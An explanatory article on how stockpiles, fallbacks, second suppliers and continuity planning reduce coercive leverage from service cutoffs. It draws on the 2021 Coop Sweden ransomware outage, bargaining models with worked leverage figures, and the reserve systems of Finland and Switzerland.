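# Strategic reserves and continuity planning as defenses against coercion by service cutoff

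## How does cutting off a service give someone power, and what could take that power away?

Service-denial coercion means demanding a concession by stopping, or threatening to stop, a service that the other side needs. The service may be fuel, electricity, card payments, satellite internet or, more recently, access to AI models. Countries, companies and households protect themselves with stocks of food and fuel, backup systems, second suppliers, home production, and continuity plans, which set out how an organisation keeps its essential work going after losing sites, staff or systems. These measures have a long record against accidental disruptions but a much shorter one against an opponent who wants them to fail.

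Suppose a small town's supermarket, filling station and pharmacy all take payments and order stock through one outside IT company, and that company's systems stop on a Friday evening. Something similar happened in Sweden for about a week in July 2021. Criminals altered a tool made by Kaseya, a software company in Miami, used it to encrypt the files of hundreds of businesses, and demanded payment to decrypt them. On the Saturday, the grocery chain Coop closed all of its roughly 800 shops because the tills could not take money, according to ESM's *Cyber attack affects 800 Coop Sweden stores*, a report in a supermarket trade magazine. The state railways and a pharmacy chain also had trouble. Coop did not deal with Kaseya directly, but its payment supplier, Visma Esscom, used Kaseya's software, according to Truesec's *Coop's business restored within 6 days after Kaseya attack*, an account from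 the security firm that helped the chain recover. The shops also lost their scales, gates and self-scanning.

For a day, this is a nuisance, and people eat what is in the cupboard or go to another shop. The Nomad Today reported that about 550 Coop shops had reopened by the Tuesday, many of them taking payment only through an app. By 9 July all the Coop shops were open. A full week without any of the three businesses would be much worse for the town because the losses compound. A driver with no fuel cannot reach the supermarket in the next town, and a patient whose tablets run out on Wednesday cannot wait until Friday for more.

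Coop's outage ended long before three months, so we can only guess how a town would cope with one that lasted that long. The same bad first weekend could lead to either of two outcomes. By the third month, shopkeepers might have gone back to cash and paper or signed up with another IT company, with residents grumbling about the queues. Or there might be no other company able to take them on and too many prescriptions to handle on paper, in which case the town might agree to nearly anything the IT company, or whoever controls it, asked for.

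### Coercer, target and leverage

The coercer threatens the cutoff, and the target would suffer it. The coercer's leverage is the largest concession the target would make to avoid the cutoff. If an outage would cost a town two million euros, and the town cared only about money, it would pay up to two million to avoid the outage.

A threat to cut off a service is a form of bargaining, which gives the target a chance to resist. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished bargaining from taking by force. A country with enough military strength can seize what it wants regardless of what the enemy prefers, but a country that bargains has to make the other party prefer an outcome the bargainer can accept. A coercer who stops a service has to bargain, because the cutoff alone brings in no minerals, money or votes. The target has to hand them over, and it will do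 so only if giving in looks better than going without the service.

American negotiators seeking Ukrainian minerals raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's military relies, according to three unnamed sources cited in Shalal and Roulette's February 2025 Reuters report, *US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. One source said Ukraine had heard, during meetings with US envoy Keith Kellogg, that it faced an imminent shutoff if it did not reach a deal. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns Starlink, denied the report, according to an editor's note on The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to shut off Starlink if Ukraine won't sign minerals deal*. If the sources were right, the US government tried to coerce Ukraine by threatening to stop a service it did not own.

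Many cutoffs involve no demand. The law professor Theodore Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, traced how Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU put Nayara on a sanctions list in July 2025. He found no public evidence that the EU had ordered the suspension. The more likely explanation is caution. EU guidance treats services as "economic resources", which nobody under EU jurisdiction may supply to a listed company, and a multinational can most easily avoid a breach by suspending service before checking whether it has to. Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in 2022 while still solvent, because banks and digital suppliers dropped it after the US and Britain had sanctioned its Russian parent. Christakis stresses that such cutoffs are rare and narrow, and that several governments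 can cause them. They still matter for estimating leverage, because they are evidence that cutoffs are possible and effective, whether or not anyone has yet used one to make a demand. The same worry now extends to AI. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argued this July that the US government cannot promise its allies that it will never cut off their access to American AI.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

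The two versions of the town differ in a way that *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012; first published in 1977) makes precise by distinguishing sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change hurts while the target keeps its existing policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the target has changed its policies to cope. The book's example is two countries that each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise hits both equally at first. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is more vulnerable.

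They also describe three hypothetical countries, A, B and C, facing the same shock. A suffers most at first, but it changes policy and by the third period suffers almost no harm. B and C suffer less at first but can do little to reduce the harm. A coercer who looked only at the first weeks would mistakenly target A, even though the harm to B and C lasts longer.

People often confuse sensitivity with vulnerability, usually by quoting an import share. The United States bought about 85 percent of its bauxite abroad when Keohane and Nye were writing, and they pointed out that this figure couldn't show how vulnerable the country was without an estimate of how much substitutes would cost and how long they would take to obtain. The figure that dominates today's European debate is the share of Europe's cloud market held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which Christakis puts at more than 72 percent.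 That share is good evidence of sensitivity, but Europe's vulnerability depends on how long its hospitals and ministries would need to switch providers and what they would lose during the move.

The coercer's own losses also matter. In the grain trade of 1972 to 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union each affected the other with their decisions, and American grain prices rose sharply when the Soviet Union bought. But the United States had more power because it had better alternatives. If trade stopped, it could store the grain, let domestic prices fall or send more food aid abroad, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and cut meat consumption.

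Keohane and Nye treat uneven dependence as only a first approximation of who will prevail. The weaker side may care more about the issue, be more united or be more willing to suffer, as North Vietnam was against the United States. It may also respond with force. Japan responded to the American embargo of 1940–41 by attacking Pearl Harbor.

Low vulnerability also does little to protect a target that cannot survive until its new policies take effect. Whether it can survive depends on its days of cover, meaning how long a reserve meets essential need with no new supply, and its replacement time, meaning how long the target needs to get a supply that the coercer does not control. A town with ten days of medicines and a ninety-day wait for a new supplier faces eighty days without essential medicines, even if it would manage well afterwards, and the coercer will take that gap into account when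 making its demand.

### Four ways to reduce leverage

A target can hold stocks, keep a fallback, switch supplier or produce the thing itself.

Switzerland relies heavily on reserves, which it obliges private companies to hold as compulsory stocks. In autumn 2022, very low water on the Rhine coincided with serious trouble on international railways, and together they threatened the country's oil imports. The compulsory stocks met normal demand throughout, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Portrait*. Stocks like these can cover a shortage for a time, but they don't secure further supplies.

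A fallback is a second way of providing a service, usually slower or poorer than the first. Coop's was its Scan + Pay phone app, which it rolled out widely within days while hundreds of technicians worked in shifts to update the tills in each shop, according to the chain's statement on bakenet.eu's *Coop Sweden*. A fallback also gives people time, often more than a stock does, because an app does not run out the way diesel does. But some customers have no smartphone, and an app that needs the mobile network does not work when that network fails.

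Switching suppliers can end dependence on a particular coercer, but it creates a new dependence on someone else, and some of what the old service held tends to be lost. When Microsoft suspended its services, Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email. Its staff could write to one another again, but Rediff could not recover their earlier messages and data, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. A new supplier may also be too small, which is a concern with Ukraine's alternatives to Starlink. By March 2025 the French-based operator Eutelsat was discussing with the EU how it might supply Ukraine. Eutelsat claimed to match Starlink's coverage and speed of response in Europe, with about 600 satellites in low orbit against Starlink's 7,000 or so, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telecoms company Eutelsat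 in talks with EU to provide satellite internet* (2025). Even if the company's description of its own product is accurate, a network can cover a whole country without having the capacity to carry all its traffic.

Home production is the only one of the four that can remove the outside supplier. It is usually the slowest and most expensive, and geography rules it out for some goods, as it largely did for oil in Japan. In April, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency (2026) published a fictional war scenario that describes how a country might move to home production. In this plan, which Finland has not had to carry out, stockpiles would first give businesses time to change what they make. If the crisis dragged on, permanent new production would replace temporary arrangements, and Finns would choose equipment they could repair and manage domestically over the cheapest option.

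Christakis doubts that full self-sufficiency in digital services is worth attempting in most cases. A country that builds its own isolated systems pays to recreate what others have already built, loses the benefits of scale, and still needs updates, security certificates and components from abroad. This objection is weaker against keeping a small domestic capacity for the few functions that a country cannot do without.

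The measures work best in sequence. Stocks and fallbacks sustain the target for the weeks or months it needs to switch suppliers or start its own production. A country with large stocks but no plan for when they run out only delays its concession, which may help if the coercer is impatient but otherwise helps very little.

### Deterrence by denial

Reserves and continuity plans limit the damage once a cutoff has begun, and they may also discourage anyone from trying one. NATO (2019) describes deterrence by denial as convincing an adversary not to attack because the attack would not achieve its objectives. It also argues that better-prepared countries have fewer weaknesses that others can use as leverage.

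A coercer that stops a service loses sales. Its other customers become worried and start looking for other suppliers, and the target may retaliate. The coercer will accept these losses and risks if it expects a concession worth more. If it thinks the target can hold out for a year and will have a new supplier in six months, it will expect the losses but no concession.

In *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis (2025) distinguish the strategy of denial from punishment, where the target threatens to hurt the coercer in return, and from entanglement, where the coercer also depends on the target and would hurt itself by breaking the tie. They describe China as combining resilience in critical sectors with ready retaliatory measures and a population prepared to absorb economic shocks.

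Deterrence by denial depends on the coercer expecting a cutoff to fail, so a secret reserve can help the target endure a cutoff but can't deter one. Exaggerating a reserve might deter coercers until one of them tests it by cutting off the service.

It is very hard to know how often denial has prevented a threat, since threats that are never made go unrecorded, but past cases give some reason to doubt that it always does. *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined eight cases of Chinese economic coercion since 2010, against countries from Japan to Lithuania, and judged that the coercion "simply is not very effective". China kept trying anyway. Most of these cases concerned trade in goods, so the parallel with services is loose, but they suggest that poor odds do not always deter a coercer. It may misjudge the target, or it may want to influence other countries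 too. Ghiretti and colleagues count consistent coercive action among the ways China builds credibility, and by that reasoning a demand that fails against Lithuania could still be worthwhile if it frightens another country. Preparation reduces what the coercer can extract from the prepared country, but it is less certain to prevent the attempt.

### Accidents and adversaries

Unlike a drought or a storm, such as the drought that disrupted Swiss supplies on the Rhine in 2022, a coercer may choose when the outage starts, prolong it and attack the backup. It can wait for January, or for the week when stocks are lowest. If it learns that the target has sixty days of fuel, it can plan for seventy. It can put pressure on the second supplier, and if it also controls refilling or repair, the reserve may never recover once the target starts to use it. After a storm, the supplier normally sends its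 own engineers to help the customer, but in a case of coercion the supplier may refuse to send them.

Unlike the weather, an adversary that cuts off a service can be pressured to restore it. It has costs, allies and customers to consider, and it can sometimes be sued. After Microsoft cut off Nayara's services, Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a scheduled hearing, after talks with the EU.

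The attack that closed Coop falls somewhere in between. The criminals acted deliberately and wanted money, but once they had locked the files they appear to have left the technicians alone, so the recovery looked much like recovery from any large breakdown. According to ESM, Peter Hultqvist, Sweden's defence minister at the time, warned that in a different geopolitical situation a government might attack the same way to shut down society. Such a government would have good reason to attack the app and the repaired tills as well.

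Most of the evidence on preparedness comes from accidents. When a reserve performs well in a drought, it shows that the fuel was there, the pumps worked and officials knew how to release it. A reserve that fails in any of these ways would hardly do better against an opponent. But success in an accident is much weaker evidence of how the reserve would perform when an opponent is managing the cutoff.

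Planning has had the same bias. NATO observed in 2019 that contingency plans focused on the most probable short-term disruptions, and that companies had mainly tried to minimise their own costs. Emergency powers suited open war better than the grey area before it, and few member states had recently tested them. Some governments have since begun to rehearse for deliberate cutoffs. Finland told Politico that it had simulated an American "kill switch", in which digital services are shut down, according to heise online's *Digital hostage*.

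## How much does a reserve change the bargaining?

A reserve lets the target wait, and the coercer cannot threaten it with losses on days when it has enough. A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose a country loses v for each day on which it cannot meet its essential needs. It has R days of cover and a replacement time of T days, and it starts looking for a new supplier on the day the cutoff begins. It will then go short for T − R days, or not at all if the reserve outlasts the search. The coercer's leverage is therefore:

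leverage = v × max(0, T − R)

The term max(0, T − R) is the larger of T − R and zero. If v is €100 million a day and T is 180 days, the coercer's leverage is €18 billion with no reserve, €9 billion with 90 days of cover, and zero with 180 days.

How much a reserve helps depends heavily on when officials start looking for another supplier. If they wait until the tanks are empty, the reserve only delays the 180-day shortage and the €18 billion loss.

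The formula gives a ceiling, and the two sides may settle well below it. A reserve may also improve the terms of ordinary trade. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, modelled an oil trade in which the importer's ability to withstand an embargo affects the price it negotiates. They started from the observations that competition alone does not always settle the price of oil and that nobody can enforce a long-term delivery contract across a border. If they are right, a reserve can recover some of its cost even in years without a cutoff.

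### The coercer's own losses

Suppose the cutoff also costs the coercer €20 million a day. While the reserve lasts, the target suffers no serious harm and has no reason to give in. The coercer has to bear this loss until the reserve runs out, with no hope of collecting anything before then.

| Days of cover | Most the target would concede | Coercer's losses before the reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|
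| 0 | €18 billion | 0 |
| 90 | €9 billion | €1.8 billion |
| 150 | €3 billion | €3 billion |
| 180 | 0 | €3.6 billion |

With a 150-day reserve, the coercer would only break even. With a larger one, it would lose by carrying out its threat, even if the target still faced a gap of nearly a month. If c is the coercer's daily loss, the break-even reserve is vT / (v + c). This estimate favors the coercer because it assumes the target concedes as much as it is willing to. A coercer that expected only half that amount would break even at about 129 days.

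A reserve of this size is better at preventing a cutoff than at ending one. If the target has 160 days of cover, a coercer deciding whether to start a cutoff would have to lose €3.2 billion to win at most €2 billion. If it starts anyway, perhaps because it has underestimated the reserve, it cannot recover what it has already lost. After 60 days, waiting out the remaining 100 would cost it another €2 billion, and from then on it does better to continue than to stop.

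The size of c depends on what the coercer sells. Konrad and Thum, in *Elusive Effects of Fossil Energy Resource Export Embargoes*, point out that a country selling oil or gas exchanges an asset in the ground for a financial one, so if an embargo stops the sale, the country still has the oil or gas. The same reasoning applies when a country withholds its own oil, though their paper is about embargoes on a country's exports. It doesn't apply to most services, because a day of satellite connection that goes unsold can't be sold later. But a large company may lose little by cutting off one customer. If the company loses only €1 million a day, the target needs about 178 days of cover before the cutoff stops being worthwhile, which is almost the whole replacement time.

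### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows T in advance. Suppose a country has 180 days of cover, and finding a new supplier will take either 120 or 240 days, with equal probability. The reserve covers the average search time, but the expected loss is still €3 billion. A 240-day search would leave the country short for 60 days and cost it €6 billion, and the 60 days of stock left over after a 120-day search would save it nothing. Uncertainty about R has the same effect, so a cautious country would hold more days of cover than its best guess of T, especially if the coercer can obstruct the search.

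R also depends on how people behave. If rationing cuts consumption by a third, a 90-day stock lasts 135 days and leverage falls to €4.5 billion, although rationing has drawbacks of its own. If people panic and take 50% more than usual, the same stock lasts 60 days and leverage rises to €12 billion. Companies can also stockpile, whether from panic or for profit. Hubbard and Weiner noted in *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (1986) that analysts blamed private stock-building for much of the rise in crude oil prices during two of the three previous supply shocks.

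A coercer may also threaten the same country again. A country that holds out for 90 days and then settles has used up its reserve, so if it still depends on the same supplier, the next threat carries €18 billion of leverage instead of €9 billion. But repeated threats encourage targets to prepare. Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, argued that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes, and that the United States had acquired the opposite reputation. Smith pointed to evidence that the Soviet Union had tried in the 1970s to reduce its reliance on Western technology but not on imported grain, and suggested that Soviet policymakers may have felt more exposed to pressure over technology.

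Domestic politics can waste a reserve. Murphy and Oliveira argue that the United States has not used its Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's store of crude oil, effectively against oil shocks because politicians tend to hoard the oil during a crisis and bureaucratic procedures delay its sale. Oil that a government will not release adds nothing to R. A government that faces an election in the second month of a cutoff may also give in long before its reserve runs out.

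### Models in which both sides plan ahead

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, studied a cartel that keeps prices high, and treated an embargo as the extreme case of an infinite price. In their basic model, one cartel sells to one country and sets the price in each period. Consumers buy what they want at that price, and the government decides how much more to buy and store. The model assumes that production and storage cost nothing, supply never runs out, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. It leaves out politics.

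In the two-period case with an interest rate of 5 percent, the government stocks up in the first period and releases everything in the second. The cartel charges 3.4 percent above the normal monopoly price in the first period, then 27.6 percent below it in the second, when the released stock weakens demand. The country ends up 7.7 percent better off after paying for the stock, and the cartel gains 6 percent. The cartel could have charged the monopoly price in both periods and simply received some of its income earlier, so it changes its prices only because that earns it even more. A supplier that only wants money may therefore welcome its customer's reserve, though one that wants a political concession has less reason to.

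Their results change sharply if one side can commit itself in advance. A cartel that can commit threatens to sell nothing in the second period unless the country first buys a large stock at more than the monopoly price, and it promises free supplies later if the country complies. The country then does worse than if stockpiling had been impossible. If the country can commit itself instead, it promises to buy a large stock at a low enough price and threatens to buy none otherwise. The cartel then earns no more than it would have without stockpiling. Size alone is therefore an unreliable measure of a reserve's value, because a coercer with a believable threat can exploit the target's need for stocks.

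Thirty years later, Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, asked how large the American reserve would have to be to stop OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, from restricting output at all. The reserve in his model deters mainly by punishment, whereas the simple formula describes deterrence by denial. If OPEC cuts output, the United States floods the market with stored oil and drives down the price. The two sides interact indefinitely, and OPEC knows that once the reserve is empty it can restrict output without fear of reprisal.

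Ahn calculated that the United States would need a reserve equal to 505 days of its total oil consumption. At the time it had a little over 30. If a full embargo cost OPEC's members 70 percent of their GDP instead of 10 percent, 338 days would be enough, which fits the simpler model's result that a coercer with more to lose is easier to deter. If the rich countries of the OECD held a joint reserve, each would need 409 days. But the requirement rises to 688 days if other producers and consumers respond less to prices, and to 753 days if the world economy stops growing. Because the range is so wide, the estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude. Ahn recommended at least 400 days and warned that even this might be too little, since the exporters had built up enough cash to survive a price war.

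A reserve's days of cover can increase even if no one adds oil to it. By July 2019 the American reserve held the equivalent of 440 days of net imports, according to testimony from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which attributed the rise to surging oil supply. That exceeded the 400 days of imports that Ahn had suggested as a cheaper alternative to 400 days of total consumption. But Ahn's deterrent also requires a government that is ready to sell quickly, so the hoarding that Murphy and Oliveira describe would undermine it.

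*Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) is also about managing reserves under the threat of an embargo. *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) adds the search for a substitute. In Bahel's model, an importing country does not know when an embargo will come or how long it will last, and it can pay for research into a substitute that would free it from the threat. He finds that the country should aim for a reserve that declines over time, and that its incentive to develop a substitute grows as the reserve shrinks.

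A full reserve also weakens the incentive to find a replacement. The simple formula treats days of cover (R) and replacement time (T) as independent, but officials who feel safe may delay the search. If a country adds 90 days of cover and its replacement time rises from 180 days to 230, the coercer's leverage is €14 billion instead of the €9 billion the country expected.

### Do public stocks replace private ones?

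Companies and traders hold stocks too, partly because they hope to sell at high prices in a crisis. Dresch (1984), in *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy*, argued that traders store less when the government has a stockpile of minerals, because they expect it to sell in wartime and push prices down. Suppose companies in the example country hold 40 days of cover and the government adds 90. If the companies keep all their stocks, the country has 130 days and leverage is €5 billion. If they sell 30 days' worth, it has 100 days and leverage is €8 billion.

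Dresch also feared that large public stocks would hide the cost of a conflict and make governments more willing to provoke one. He preferred to leave storage to the market, provided owners could trust the government not to seize their stocks or control prices in a war. He admitted this condition might be so unlikely to hold that his argument was purely academic.

Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, agreed that public storage needs some distortion in the private market to justify it. But they counted any future price ceiling that the government cannot rule out as such a distortion, and showed that public storage can substantially reduce the harm the ceiling does. Traders have good reason to expect price controls. The United States had them during the Korean War, and Haar (2019), in the Cato Institute's *Good Money after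 Bad?*, argues that the controls worsened the 1951 oil shortage.

Displacement also has a limit, because companies cannot sell more than they hold. Dresch accepted that once a public stock has displaced all the private stocks held for war, each further unit adds fully to the national total. *Strategic oil stocks and public-private interactions*, a report from the research organisation Resources for the Future, describes numerical experiments in which public oil stocks displaced private speculation in moderate crises but not in severe ones, which a coercer would most want to threaten.

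Private traders will store too little oil, which is a reason for governments to hold stocks. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that when a stockpile makes an embargo less likely, everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing towards it. Even a trader with perfect foresight would earn no crisis profit from a cutoff that his own stock had helped to prevent. This case for public stocks holds even if governments foresee oil disruptions no better than traders, who watch the market minute by minute. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that they don't, and it may well be right.

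Requiring companies to hold stocks may not solve the problem either, if they can count stocks they would have held anyway. Vincent, of the US Department of Energy, argues that such mandates do little to improve energy security. Switzerland's compulsory stocks met normal demand in 2022, which suggests that a mandate's effect depends on how a country designs and enforces it.

### Can a secret reserve deter?

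A government may want to hide its stocks so that a coercer cannot plan around them or attack them. But a coercer who doesn't know about the stocks may impose a cutoff that disclosing them would have prevented.

Suppose the coercer, still losing €20 million a day, thinks the target is equally likely to have 60 or 170 days of cover. If the target has 60 days, the coercer would gain up to €10.8 billion after its own losses, but if the target has 170, it would lose €2.4 billion if it persisted to the end. Its expected gain is €4.2 billion, so it goes ahead. A target with 170 days of cover would then suffer a cutoff it could have avoided by proving the size of its reserve.

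A poorly stocked country has more to gain from secrecy than a well-stocked one, but this advantage may not last. If well-stocked countries publish their figures, coercers will take silence as a sign of weakness.

The obvious compromise is to publish the total and let outsiders check it, while keeping the locations and weak points of the storage sites secret. The coercer must also believe that the government will use the reserve. Ahn suggested that the United States could avoid the cost of buying oil by setting aside oil still in the ground, but only if it also built the wells, pipelines and anything else needed to bring that oil to market in time. Otherwise, OPEC would have no reason to take the reserve seriously.

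### Is a reserve worth its cost?

Much of the cost of a reserve is the money tied up in its contents. Haar estimates that the United States has spent about $5 billion on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve itself and over $20 billion on filling it.

Suppose a day's essential supply costs the example country €20 million, so a 90-day reserve costs €1.8 billion. At 4 percent interest, tying up that money costs €72 million a year. Storage and spoilage might add another 2 percent, or €36 million, for a total of €108 million a year. In a cutoff that lasts until the country finds a new supplier, the reserve prevents €9 billion of losses. If such a cutoff has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected saving is €180 million a year, so the reserve is worth its cost. It breaks even at an annual probability of 1.2 percent, or about one such cutoff every 83 years.

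The case for a 90-day reserve is weaker if most cutoffs are short. In a 30-day cutoff, the reserve saves only €3 billion and 60 days of stock go unused. If cutoffs were always that short, the country would need to expect one about every 28 years to justify holding all 90 days.

Ahn similarly estimated that his much larger reserve would cost $532 billion, including the oil needed to keep pace with a growing economy, and produce benefits worth about $3.8 trillion. For the benefits, he assumed that the reserve would eliminate half the harm from the worst oil price shocks. That seems optimistic, because the threat of a price war might restrain a cartel but would not prevent a revolution or a war from interrupting supply.

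A few extra days of reserves can be unusually valuable if they deter a cutoff. A country with 140 days of cover still faces €4 billion of leverage, and a coercer losing €20 million a day would still profit from a cutoff. Eleven more days of cover would cost the country about €13 million a year and be just enough to make a cutoff unprofitable. If a cutoff happened anyway, those days would save the country €1.1 billion. If the coercer knows about the extra days and makes the same calculation, the reserve could deter the cutoff and save the whole €4 billion.

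## What do Finland, Sweden and Switzerland hold in reserve, and who pays?

A country's national reserve is made up of many stocks, and different people often own them, pay for them and decide when to open them. A model can simplify this to one stock with one owner and a known number of days of cover. In Finland, the state owns a large reserve of last resort on top of what companies hold. In Switzerland, companies own nearly everything. Sweden got rid of its big state stores after the Cold War and issued its first new grain tender in October 2025.

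### Finland

Security of supply is the Nordic term for a state's duty to keep essential goods and services available in a crisis. Each Finnish ministry has this duty in its own field, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates their work. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which answers to that ministry, manages the state's stocks and organises cooperation with companies.

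Companies hold the stocks closest to everyday use. The law requires fuel importers, power and heating plants, drug manufacturers, medicine importers and health care facilities to keep stocks. Other companies can agree to hold extra raw materials, which they finance with a subsidised loan and a state guarantee. They own these materials and rotate them through normal production, but need the ministry's permission to draw on them. The arrangement has a reputation for being bureaucratic, according to the Finnish Government's 2022 *Government Report on Security of Supply*.

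The state's own emergency stocks come last. They contain grain, imported fuels, medicines, hospital supplies, alloys, chemicals and other critical raw materials. Only the government can release them, and it normally does so only in a major nationwide disruption. The state avoids goods that spoil or quickly become obsolete, such as ready-made meals and technical components that need frequent replacement. Much of the stock is therefore raw material, which stores well but is useful only while mills, refineries and factories still work.

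In 2018, Finland's government set a target of holding enough food grain for at least six months of average human consumption, less than the commonly quoted nine months, and enough imported fuel for five months of normal consumption. A new decision replaced those targets in 2024. Actual stocks may differ from the targets.

Finland's state stocks make up most of the National Emergency Supply Fund, which the National Emergency Supply Agency manages outside the state budget. The fund's balance sheet totaled €1.97 billion in 2025, according to the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. Its regular income is a strategic stockpile fee, a small charge on energy introduced in 1992. As of 2022, the government had never adjusted the fee for inflation, and most of the revenue came from fossil fuels, which Finns were using less. In 2025 the fee brought in €36.4 million, while stockpiling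 cost €40.0 million.

A new act, in force since 1 April 2026, raises the fee and moves most of it onto electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The agency's web page *Funding* gives expected revenue of €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The 2027 figure is about €16 for each of Finland's 5.6 million residents, though companies will pay part of it through their electricity bills.

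Finnish officials tend to regard their network of companies as more valuable than the stockpiles. Companies in each critical industry meet in permanent groups called pools. The 27 pools include ones for electricity, ports, water supply, insurance and digital services. They plan for disruptions and pass information to the agency, which uses it to follow the national situation. Participation is mostly voluntary, and companies join partly because the planning helps their own business.

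Relying on this network is awkward when the danger is coercion, because private companies run most of Finland's critical infrastructure and many of them have foreign owners. In 2025, the agency's board included the managing director of Microsoft Finland. Such a person can help planners understand the systems that Finnish organisations use, but Microsoft is also a supplier whose withdrawal Finland might have to plan for. The April reform abolished the board, and a steering group of ministry representatives now oversees the agency's strategy.

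#### The auditors' criticism

Finland's emergency supply fund has large assets but little cash. *Funding base for security of supply* (National Audit Office of Finland, 2025) found that most of the fund's assets were stockpiled materials and that income from the fee that finances it had almost halved since the early 2000s, adjusted for inflation. In a cutoff, a government may want to pay a new supplier quickly, and it can't do that with stockpiled goods such as grain. The fund can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission, which would help.

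The auditors mainly complained that nobody could see what security of supply costs. Ministries do not track how much they spend on it, and the state budget does not show which spending goes toward it. The government's 2024 decision sets objectives without giving their cost or ranking them in case money runs short. Companies bear a significant part of the cost, but no one knows how much extra they spend.

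The agency had also used the fund to pay other authorities' bills, including the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre. A parliamentary committee had already objected to those salaries in 2021. The auditors also thought the agency's chief executive had too much authority, since he or she was responsible both for steering the companies the fund owns and for managing the risks.

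The government had a bill before parliament when the auditors reported, and the act that followed deals with some of this. The agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, now come from the national budget, which parliament votes on. The agency published new internal control guidelines this spring. It agrees with the auditors that it is short of money, and its annual review describes persistent deficits and important measures it had to forgo. But none of these changes would show parliament how much each ministry spends on security of supply.

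### Switzerland

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, decides which goods are essential, and its economics department decides how many months of demand the stocks must cover. Companies must then buy, own and store the goods under contracts with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply (FONES, or BWL in German). About 280 companies held compulsory stocks at the end of 2025, according to FONES's *Strategic stockpiling*.

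In Switzerland, for example, anyone who imports more than a set minimum of coffee must sign a contract to keep a certain quantity, of a certain quality, at a named place. The importer buys the beans and can finance them with a bank loan that the federal government guarantees, which makes the credit cheap. It also pays a levy on its imports into a guarantee fund run by the food industry's stockpiling organisation. The fund compensates the importer for storage and interest, and covers the loss if the price of coffee falls while the beans are in the warehouse. The importer sells the old beans through its usual channels and replaces them with new ones. Coffee drinkers ultimately pay for all this in the price of coffee, as set out in FONES's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023).

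The fund for oil products also collects a charge on imports. The funds for fertiliser, medicines and natural gas collect a charge when a product first goes on sale in Switzerland, wherever it was made.

Few companies need the loan guarantee. At the end of 2025, only 34 had guaranteed loans, which totaled CHF 132 million against stocks worth CHF 2.57 billion, according to BWL's yearly supervision report, *Berichterstattung über die Aufsichtstätigkeit und die Garantiefonds der Pflichtlagerorganisationen* (2026). The guarantees had caused no losses in three years. The report lists 261 active holders, slightly fewer than the 280 given elsewhere. Inspectors made 832 checks during the year and found 19 breaches.

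The report also gives the required months of cover and the actual stock for almost every product. Some of the main ones at the end of 2025 were:

| Product | Months required | Stock compared with the required amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 3 | equal |
| Rice | 4 | +3% |
| Bread wheat | 4 | +15% |
| Cooking oils and fats | 4 | −6% |
| Coffee | 3 | −8% |
| Petrol | 4.5 | +4% |
| Diesel | 4.5 | +3% |
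| Heating oil | 4.5 | +43% |
| Aviation fuel | 3 | −26% |
| Anti-infectives for people | 3 | +6% |
| Vaccines | 4 | −4% |
| General immunoglobulins | 2 | −85% |

The gap in aviation fuel opened because the required amount rose from 393,000 to 497,000 cubic metres in a year while the stock grew only slightly, as a comparison with FONES's *Berichterstattung* for 2024 shows. FONES calculates requirements from average demand over the past three years, and the oil companies take time to catch up. It considers the differences in fuel stocks normal. Still, if supplies had been cut off on that date, Switzerland would have had about 2.2 months of aviation fuel instead of three.

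Immunoglobulins, which are antibodies taken from donated blood plasma, are harder to stockpile. Supplies were so unreliable that the authorities suspended the stockpiling duty for a year, until the end of 2025. By then companies held 58 kilograms instead of 375. Once a product is scarce, filling a reserve means taking it from patients who need it now. A country worried about a supplier should therefore build its stocks while that supplier is still delivering normally.

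Switzerland stores substitutes for some goods that are too difficult to store. It has no large underground gas stores, partly because of its geology, so companies hold heating oil for industrial plants that can burn either fuel. This works only because those plants already have the equipment to switch.

FONES can release up to 20 percent of the stock of a product on its own authority to bridge a short gap in supply. A larger release needs an order from the head of the economics department. The company licensed to sell a drug applies for its release, which generally takes one or two weeks, according to FONES's *Measures*. The medicine stocks have covered 136 active substances since January 2026.

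#### The attempt to remove coffee

In 2019, the Swiss authorities planned to take coffee off the list of required reserves because it has almost no nutritional value. Suppliers and consumers objected, and the Federal Council dropped the plan, partly on "psychological grounds", according to SwissCommunity, a website for Swiss citizens abroad. Companies are now building up coffee stocks to meet the three-month requirement.

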